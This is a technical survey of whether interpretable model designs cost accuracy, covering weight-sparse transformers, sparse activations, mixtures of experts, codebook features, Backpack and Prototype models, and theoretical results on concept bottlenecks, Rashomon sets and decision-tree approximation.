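The OpenAI team hopes to study sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in dense ones. It doesn't propose to build leading models this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that weight sparsity comes at "a terrible cost" and that he accepts the downside of having to pretrain a new model because the circuits are so clean.

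### Are the circuits really there?

A pruning procedure that searches thousands of nodes for a small circuit might find one that the full model doesn't use. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result was weaker on the third.

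Drori then ran the pruning procedure on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and action and "when" after a woman's. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned with examples in which the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none because they chose the opposite of the second person's gender.

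Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which usually gives smaller circuits than replacing them with their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the resulting circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" had about 100 nodes. Drori criticizes the pruning method, not the sparse training. A reader of the post suggested leaving random or adversarially chosen groups of nodes outside the circuit switched on, so that the procedure can't rely on one convenient set of deletions. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing.

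In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test individual weights instead of pruning. They delete a single weight, find the text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else must recover no more than 25%. The rule must also hold on ten new samples of text.

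By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model had a good description, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on stories. This compares with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as the story model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small general model. The percentages understate the difference between the sparse story model and its dense counterpart, because the dense model has about 5,000 nonzero weights for every 100 in the sparse one. Even in the sparse model, about 90 of those 100 lack a good description, compared with more than 4,900 of the 5,000 in the dense model. However, the two models were matched on architecture, not performance, and the dense one is probably more capable.

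### Bridges to an existing model

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes getting around the inefficiency either by finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began work on extraction with "bridges". They train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and add a pair of translators before every attention and MLP layer. One translator converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and the other converts them back.

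The sparse model still learns to predict text. One further loss penalises errors in translating activations between the two models. Another penalises changes in the predictions when one model's translated activations run through the rest of the other model. If both losses are low, the two models should be doing similar things at similar depths.

Gao and colleagues tried this on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model paired with it, they found a channel that recorded the type of quotation mark. They changed the channel's value from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, whose probability for a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line of code with a colon, worked less well.

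Bridges make this a two-stage method, with the usual risk that the explanation is unfaithful because the sparse partner may reach the same prediction by a different route. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. Training the sparse partner also still takes extra compute. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing it by covering only a narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

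### Sparse activations and small experts

Keeping the weights dense and limiting how many neurons can be active at once has much smaller drawbacks. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) builds the TopK rule from sparse autoencoders into the network. Its main model, trained on children's stories, has five layers. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active pass anything on.

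Each neuron's score measures how well a language model can classify new passages using its own description of when the neuron is active. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 in a dense model with the same loss. A dense model with equally wide layers scored 0.667, so width alone doesn't explain the difference.

To match the dense model's loss, the sparse model needed MLP layers eight times as wide. That works out at about three times the arithmetic per layer if the software skips inactive neurons, or nearly six times if it doesn't, because the network has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the top eight. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted:

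loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the width of the MLP layers relative to the rest of the network, and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide offsets that increase. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that large sparse models might not have to perform worse, but the fit comes from one small architecture and very simple text.

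The model also allows a rare test of extraction after training, because its true parts are known: each MLP layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each active neuron. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's output, with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest learned feature was only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. When they trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, they could measure superposition directly, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons.

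Mixtures of experts apply a similar idea to groups of neurons. A router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Large language models already use this design to save compute. In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), the experts in image models were more specialised when there were 1,024 of them than when there were 32. With 32, experts sometimes grouped unrelated images, such as alligators, limousines and a quilt.

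*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) raises the number of experts to 262,144 per layer. Its parameter count grows with the square root of the number of experts, so four times as many experts need twice the parameters. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, report performance comparable to dense models and features more interpretable than those of sparse autoencoders. One of their baselines was GPT-2, from 2019, so beating it is little evidence of how much performance such a design would lose compared with current models.

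Mixture-of-experts designs, which engineers chose for efficiency, may already provide some of the benefit. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) covers twelve language models and reports that probes restricted to a single neuron often recognised a concept almost perfectly in mixture-of-experts models but did poorly in dense ones. Neurons were cleaner when fewer experts were active at once. But neurons in dense models may be more useful for interpretation than this suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, finds that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with ordinary MLP neurons as with autoencoder features.

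### Codebooks and autoencoder losses

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, fine-tune a trained network to replace a layer's activations with the sum of the few most similar vectors, called codes, from a learned library. A code is either on or off, so unlike a neuron, it can't carry hidden information in how strongly it activates.

The experiment used a transformer with 410 million parameters and text from Wikipedia articles. All the models in the table were fine-tuned on the same text.

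| Model | Loss (nats) | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 410M, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, 100 codes per MLP layer | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |

The version that Tamkin and colleagues analysed, with eight codes per attention head, did no better than an ordinary model less than half its size, though they call the drop in performance modest. Codebooks on the MLP layers reduced performance more, although splitting each codebook into 16 groups lowered the loss to 2.57.

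A small transformer learned sequences generated by a machine with 100 known states. Codes identified the states with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing one state's code with another's made the network predict as if the machine were in the new state.

Training used the ordinary language-modelling loss plus a reconstruction loss that kept the codes close to the activations. The reconstruction loss adjusted only the codes, because letting it change the network damaged performance. Freezing the network and training only the codes also gave significantly worse results. The network had to adapt to the codes, but performance was best when only the language-modelling loss updated it.

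Adding a sparse autoencoder's objective to a language model's training rewards the model for activations that a dictionary can rebuild. The model can lower this loss by discarding whatever the dictionary reconstructs badly, even if its predictions depend on that information. Most published work doesn't train the model on such a loss. Steerling-8B's reconstruction loss, for example, didn't train the main network during pretraining.

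Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, keeps the language model fixed and, for the last 25 million tokens of training, also trains the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions. This removes 20% to 50% of the rise in the model's loss that the reconstruction causes. Results on tests of the features themselves were mixed, so an autoencoder that preserves predictions better isn't always easier to use.

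### Backpacks and prototypes

In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) give each word 16 "sense vectors" that stay the same in every context. One of the vectors for "science" makes the model more likely to predict words such as "fiction", another "replication" and another "settled". A transformer computes a weight for each sense vector from the text, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted sum. Editing a sense vector therefore changes the word's effect everywhere. For example, the researchers edited the vectors for "MacBook" so that the model associated it with HP instead of Apple.

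A Backpack with 170 million parameters had a perplexity of 20.1, about the same as the 20.2 of a 124-million-parameter transformer trained on the same data. The interface thus required 37% more parameters. The Backpack was better at predicting the last word of long passages (37.5% against 34.9%) but worse on a test of grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). A reader can see what each word might contribute to a prediction, but the transformer that sets the weights on those contributions is as hard to interpret as any other.

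*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with channels controlled by learned vectors called prototypes. Each layer of the model, ProtoT, has 32 prototypes, one per channel. A token writes to the channels whose prototypes it resembles, and later tokens read from them in a similar way. Each channel keeps a running average of what it has received, which creates pressure during training to reserve it for related content.

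In the largest comparison, ProtoT had a perplexity of 29.5, against 25.8 for a standard transformer, a gap of about 0.13 nats in loss. ProtoT averaged 67.6 on a set of language-understanding tests and the standard transformer averaged 71.6, but a judge model preferred ProtoT's text. With smaller versions, doubling the passage length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised ProtoT's perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0, while the standard transformer's fell slightly.

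Another language model rated how clearly each part stood for one theme, from 1 to 10. Prototypes averaged 6.5, sparse autoencoder features from the standard model at most 5.9, and the standard model's attention heads 5.0. The ratings varied a lot within each group, so the prototypes' lead over autoencoder features is modest. Blocking a prototype linked to women lowered the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6% and barely changed overall perplexity. Yordanov and colleagues warn that some prototypes mix several themes and that the prototypes' labels are approximate.

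### How the costs compare

The table converts each source's result into the extra compute an interpretable model would need to match an ordinary one. Where the source gives a gap in loss, the conversion uses a power law between loss and compute, with an exponent of 0.06 and no floor. Where it gives a difference in model size, the conversion treats compute as proportional to the number of parameters.

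| Design | What it constrains | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Nearly all connections | 100–1,000 |
| Sparse Transformer | Active MLP neurons | 3–6 |
| Codebooks, 410M model | Outputs of attention heads | 2.6–8.5 |
| ProtoT | Movement of information between tokens | 2 |
| SoLU alone | Spread of MLP activations | 1.4–2 |
| Backpack | How words add up to a prediction | 1.4 |
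| SoLU with normalisation | The same spread, before rescaling | About 1 |

These are rough figures from small models, with different texts and baselines. They are enough to reliably distinguish a factor of 2 from a factor of 100, but not from a factor of 3.

All seven designs could be called "interpretable", but the label doesn't indicate how much of the model a person can read. The two versions of SoLU show this most clearly, since they share an activation function and differ only in whether a later step can restore what it suppressed. When the later step could do this, the measured penalty disappeared, and some features probably became hidden again. The Backpack's penalty is small partly because it keeps a whole transformer to set its weights, and ProtoT keeps ordinary MLP layers. Weight sparsity leaves far fewer places for unreadable computation and has by far the largest penalty, although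 some of that comes from using chips designed for dense models.

The right constraint therefore depends on what a researcher wants to do. Editing one sense vector may be enough to stop a model from associating a word with a brand. But a researcher who wants to find out why the model will fail on a long nested list needs to trace its connections, and only the weight-sparse design was built to have few enough connections to follow them all.

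## Does theory say that interpretability must cost accuracy?

No general theorem shows that interpretable models must be less accurate. Theory gives an exact formula for what a strict concept bottleneck loses, a weaker rule for training with concept losses, and several results on when a simple model can match a complex one. Many of the assumptions behind these results fail, or are hard to check, for large neural networks.

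### What a strict bottleneck discards

Suppose a model computes concepts C from an input X and predicts a label Y from C alone. Entropy, written H, is the uncertainty in a quantity, here in nats. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the input, and it equals the lowest average log-loss that any predictor can reach from X. A predictor that sees only the concepts can do no better than H(Y|C). The bottleneck therefore raises the best achievable loss by:

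H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y|C)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the input adds about the label once the concepts are known. The equality holds because the input determines the concepts, so H(Y|X) equals H(Y|X,C). The conditional mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the concepts contain all the information in the input about the label.

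In a simple example with four equally likely bird species, a photograph always identifies the species it shows, so H(Y|X) = 0. The only concept is "red wing", which is true of two species and false of the other two. A model that predicts from this concept alone must still choose between two equally likely species, so H(Y|C) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Its accuracy cannot exceed 50%, however much data or training it gets. Adding a second, independent concept, such as "hooked beak", would distinguish the species within each pair and reduce H(Y|C) to 0.

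A bottleneck can also raise the loss without lowering accuracy. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 60% risk of a disease, the other half have a 90% risk, and the concepts don't separate the two groups. The concept model predicts a 75% risk for everyone, and its loss is about 0.06 nats higher than if it predicted each patient's actual risk. But both sets of predictions classify every patient as having the disease, so both are right 75% of the time.

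*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) bases a definition on this condition. It calls a label conditionally interpretable if no other input variable adds information about the label once someone knows the concepts. A model that needs only the concepts is far easier to check, because a complete table of a function of ten yes-or-no concepts has 1,024 rows, while a table for 100 yes-or-no pixels has about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues argue that such a short description exists by relying on the manifold hypothesis, the common assumption that real data vary in far fewer ways than they have dimensions. But the hypothesis gives no reason to expect people to have words for those ways.

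The formula also helps explain Koh and colleagues' bird results. Parisini and colleagues' classifier identified every species from the true values of the 112 attributes, so those attributes leave no information gap if the photographs are clear enough to identify the bird. In that case, the bottleneck's extra errors must come from imperfect training on limited data. With only 22 concepts, the information gap may account for much of the lost accuracy.

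Leakage or a residual channel can close the gap without adding a concept. For example, "red wing" scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 are all correct after rounding but still distinguish the four species.

### Adding a concept loss without a bottleneck

A concept loss on its own rules nothing out. It only penalises some settings of the weights more than others. Let T be the task loss and P the concept loss. Compare the best weights for a small λ₁ with the best weights for a larger λ₂. Each set is at least as good as the other on its own objective:

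T₁ + λ₁P₁ ≤ T₂ + λ₁P₂

T₂ + λ₂P₂ ≤ T₁ + λ₂P₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(P₂ − P₁) ≤ 0, so the concept loss cannot rise as λ grows. The top line then gives T₁ − T₂ ≤ λ₁(P₂ − P₁) ≤ 0, so the task loss cannot fall as λ grows.

Adding a concept loss does not always raise the task loss. If some setting of the network's weights minimises both losses, it also minimises their weighted sum for every λ, and any other minimiser of the sum has the same task loss and concept loss. If no setting that minimises the task loss also minimises the concept loss, a large enough λ will raise the task loss.

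A model with a single weight w shows how the conflict grows. Let the task loss be w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the concept loss be (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. The combined loss w² + λ(w − 1)² is lowest at w = λ/(1 + λ), which moves away from the task optimum as λ increases.

| λ | Task loss | Concept loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.008 |

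With λ at 0.1, the concept loss falls by 17% and the task loss barely changes, because the task loss is flat near its minimum. A small gap in task loss at a small λ is therefore weak evidence that a task and its concepts are compatible.

Large networks can more plausibly minimize the task loss and the concept loss together, because many settings of their weights compute almost the same function. But a network can do this with a side branch that predicts the concepts perfectly and has no effect on the output, which makes the network no easier to understand.

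The argument applies to the exact minimum of the average loss over all possible data. Koh and colleagues' multitask network, which was trained with a concept loss, made fewer mistakes on the birds than the standard network, which was trained without one. This doesn't contradict the argument, because both networks learned from a limited set of photographs.

### Limited data and limited computation

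Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, work out when a constraint helps a learner that has limited data. They don't define interpretability. They assume that someone has marked some classifiers in a large class as interpretable, and that the learner must choose among those. The learner's error rate has two parts:

error rate = approximation error + estimation error

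Approximation error is the error rate of the best classifier in the class, so shrinking the class can't lower it. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a worse classifier because the training sample was small or unrepresentative. A smaller class has fewer classifiers that fit the sample well by chance, so its estimation error is often lower.

If a restriction raises approximation error from 5% to 7% but cuts estimation error from 6% to 3%, the restricted learner does better, with a total error of 10% against 11%. In the standard bound, estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. With a hundred times as much data, it would fall to 0.3% for the restricted learner and 0.6% for the unrestricted one, which would then have the lower total error, 5.6% against 7.3%. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability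 can occur. The constraint helped in Koh and colleagues' x-ray bottleneck, which needed only a quarter of the data to match the standard network.

Restricting the class of models helps less when the unrestricted class contains a nearly perfect classifier. Estimation error can then fall in inverse proportion to the number of training examples rather than to its square root, and this faster rate may outweigh the advantage of a smaller class.

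Interpretable rules can also be computationally hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules with three alternatives, such as "fever and cough, or rash and no vaccination, or recent travel and headache". Even when a perfect rule of this form exists, no efficient algorithm can always find one from data unless the problem classes RP and NP are equal, which few computer scientists expect. However, every such rule is equivalent to a long list of conditions that must all hold, where each condition is met by any one of three options. An efficient algorithm can learn this longer form, although it may need more examples. With 20 yes-or-no variables, the algorithm has 64,000 possible conditions to consider, so the list it learns may predict perfectly but be unreadable.

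This is a worst case, and real data are often easier. Rudin (2025) reports in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that current algorithms find accurate, sparse decision trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

The statistical analysis transfers poorly to large networks. It assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the fewest training errors, and that nobody used the training data to decide which classifiers count as interpretable. Training a network doesn't guarantee the fewest errors, and developers often take their concepts from the training data. The standard bound is also uninformative for a network flexible enough to fit any labels on its training set. The split into two kinds of error still holds, but the theory can't predict their sizes. For a language model trained on a trillion tokens, estimation error is probably small, so reducing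 it with a constraint would improve accuracy little.

### The argument from many good models

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Rudin suspected in 2019 that this set, called the Rashomon set, is often large enough to contain one. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) tried to prove this. They measure the set's size by the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in a class whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best.

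One theorem by Semenova, Rudin and Parr treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random sample of 526 is enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best simple model comes close to the best complex one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156. Semenova, Rudin and Parr call the example artificial, and nobody chooses interpretable models at random. Short rules resemble one another, so it could be that none of them is among the good models.

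Another theorem replaces the random sampling with two conditions: similar models have similar losses, and every good complex model has a simple model close to it. Under these conditions, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models.

The theorem requires a nearby simple model, which assumes much of what it is meant to establish, and this requirement is hard to meet when inputs have many dimensions. Semenova, Rudin and Parr cite a result on approximating smooth functions with functions that are constant within each of N cells, as decision trees are. The guaranteed error shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of input dimensions, so halving it takes 2^d times as many cells: 32 times as many for a table with five columns, about a million times for 20 columns, and about 10³⁰⁸ times for a 32-by-32-pixel grey image. A particular function may need far fewer cells than the guarantee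 allows. Replacing the pixels with a few concepts would also avoid the problem, but then the information gap limits what the model can do.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that nobody can check some of their conditions in practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats their rule of thumb, which is to run several different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and it is worth searching for a simple model.

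### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why Rashomon ratios tend to be large for data about people. Whether someone will commit a crime in the next two years, for example, depends partly on chance, so the labels are noisy. Noise makes each model's measured loss more variable, which widens the gap between training and test performance. An analyst who notices this gap through cross-validation (testing on held-out data) switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models is close to the best.

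Suppose two models have error rates of 10% and 14% on clean labels. If random noise flips 20% of the labels, their measured error rates become 26% and 28.4%, so the difference shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the better model's score also grows from about 0.9 points to 1.4, so a difference that was obvious on clean labels becomes hard to distinguish from chance.

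The 2023 paper supports the argument with proofs for particular kinds of noise and model. Semenova, Chen and colleagues added label noise to four real datasets and found that cross-validation then chose shallower decision trees. They also found that simpler model classes had larger Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that the argument applies even if a complicated process generated the data, because the analyst still has to avoid fitting the noise.

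This reasoning depends on the amount of data. Flipping labels at random shrinks the difference between two models but doesn't remove it, so a large enough sample would still show which is better. Noise can explain why a simple model does as well as a complex one on a few thousand patients, but it wouldn't explain the same result on a billion.

Rudin restricts the claim in her 2025 paper. She writes that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes, but that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for problems without noise. She counts computer vision and language as problems without noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and agrees that very complex networks dominate both fields.

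Language doesn't fit this division well. By her definition, a problem is noisy if the label is random given the input, and the next word of a text often is. From scaling fits, Madsen and colleagues estimate that ordinary left-to-right models have a loss of about 1.9 nats that no amount of compute would remove. Large networks still predict text much better than simple models do. The amount of data and the complexity of the pattern probably matter as much as the noise.

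She calls a model simple if it fits on a sheet of paper, which includes optimised decision trees and generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature. The statistician Leo Breiman described an "Occam dilemma" between simplicity and accuracy in 2001, but she argues that he was thinking of linear models and of trees that the computers of the time could not optimise. Bruce Hoadley, a critic of Breiman at the time who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, reported that scorecards with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well, and that one slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 weights.

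### What tabular data show

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a small but consistent gap between black boxes and interpretable models on 13 tabular datasets. On the eight classification datasets, four kinds of black box had an average AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model made of smooth curves and 0.883 for a linear model.

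The performance lost by using an interpretable model could be smaller or larger than this difference of 0.017. The additive model had no interactions, which are effects of one feature that depend on another, as when two drugs are safe separately but dangerous together. An interpretable model could include a few, which might reduce the difference. But 0.917 is the average of the four black boxes, and the difference could be larger for a user who chose the best one for each dataset.

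The choice of datasets matters too. Selbæk and Hammer left out a German credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values. They also left out a dataset of telescope readings because one model's explanations failed badly on it. Both datasets appear in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), where an interpretable model won on the credit data and lost on the telescope data.

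The table below covers eight of that study's real datasets. The boosted trees column shows the better result from XGBoost and LightGBM, which are both black boxes. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up curves for single features and can also include pairs of features. The last column shows the better result from two versions of the paper's own model, whose complexity is limited.

| Dataset | Boosted trees | EBM | Complexity-limited model |
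|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 0.730 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| German credit | 0.777 | 0.789 | 0.781 |
| Heart disease | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.900 |
| Credit card default | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.772 |
| Bank marketing | 0.803 | 0.792 | 0.780 |
| FICO credit risk | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.899 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.941 |
| Telescope readings | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.912 |

On 14 real datasets from the study, the EBM matched or beat the boosted trees on seven and lost by at most 0.020 on the other seven. The average difference was close to zero. The pattern roughly fits the argument about noise. The EBM did at least as well as the boosted trees on rearrest and credit default, which no model predicted well, but fell behind on the cleaner housing and telescope data. Bank marketing was an exception, because the outcome was hard to predict and the boosted trees still led.

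The complexity-limited model did worse than the EBM on all five datasets at the bottom of the table. So a study that reports no accuracy gap for one kind of interpretable model doesn't show that a stricter kind would have none.

A model's readable structure also helps little if users don't understand its features. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood the features in two datasets, one about telephone customers and one about smokers. The researchers kept the five best-understood of the ten most useful features and report that classification performance stayed high.

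Selbæk and Hammer interpret their results as some evidence against Rudin's advice to avoid black boxes. They rebuilt predictions from explanations made with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the input features, and the rebuilt predictor scored 0.895. They argue that a user can keep the black box's accuracy and still see nearly as much as they would with the additive model.

But the rebuilt predictor is also additive, and it did slightly worse than the additive model trained directly. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining lead of 0.017 in AUROC to interactions, which their additive explanations cannot show.

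### Can a small tree imitate a network?

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a decision tree can reproduce a given yes-or-no classifier, such as a trained network. The tree may use only simple questions from a fixed set, and its depth is the largest number of questions it ever asks about one input. They prove that exactly one of three things is true:

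- No tree built from these questions can get arbitrarily close to the classifier on every distribution of data.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close, but no general limit on their depth follows from the accuracy required.
- A single maximum depth is enough for every distribution of data and every level of accuracy.

Their example is a classifier that labels points inside a circle "yes". If the tree can test only how far left or right a point lies, it can't separate points above the circle from points inside it. If it can test which side of any straight line a point lies on, it can approximate the circle as closely as desired, but it needs more lines as the data get closer to the edge. If no data fall in a thin ring just outside the circle, a polygon drawn within the ring separates the points inside the circle from those outside it perfectly. The polygon needs eight sides if the ring's width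 is one-tenth of the circle's radius, and 23 if it is one-hundredth.

Surprisingly, there is no case between the last two. If trees of some fixed depth always beat guessing by a fixed margin, however the data are distributed, then a majority vote among a limited number of them can reach any accuracy, and a single deeper tree can compute this vote. The proof assumes that the set of questions is not too flexible. For more flexible sets, the depth may grow, but only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

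The theorem guarantees very little for large networks. A maximum depth of a billion would satisfy it, and Bressan and colleagues don't address how to find the tree. Digital images and texts of limited length have only finitely many possible values. With finitely many inputs, any classifier that trees can approximate can be approximated by trees of some fixed maximum depth, so the middle case never arises and the only useful question is how large that depth is. The depth depends heavily on which tests the tree can use. A tree that can test for "red wing" may need only a few tests, while one that can test only single pixels may need an enormous number.

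### Can a simple network imitate a tree?

*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies the opposite problem. It considers networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width and measures a function's complexity by the total size of the weights needed to represent it. For a function of one variable, this is essentially the total change in slope. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1 has a slope of 10, so the slope changes by 10 at the bottom and again at the top, giving a complexity of 20. Over a distance of 0.01, the complexity is 200.

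A decision tree's output jumps instantly from 0 to 1, so its complexity is infinite. Kumar proves this for any number of input variables. With more than one variable, the complexity usually remains infinite even if a ramp replaces each jump. Blurring the whole tree makes the complexity finite, but Kumar's bound on it then grows exponentially with the number of variables.

None of this lowers accuracy if only the final decisions count. For a tree whose "yes" region is a single box, Kumar constructs a smooth score of finite complexity that reaches a fixed cut-off inside the box and nowhere else. A network with that score makes the same decisions as the tree. The trade-off appears only when the score itself must be both simple and close to the tree's zeros and ones, which someone who reads it as a probability might need.

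"Interpretable" here means that a score has a simple geometric shape, which does not guarantee that a person would recognise a concept in it. The theorems also cover only networks with one hidden layer, not deep networks, where later layers can combine and refine the results of earlier ones.
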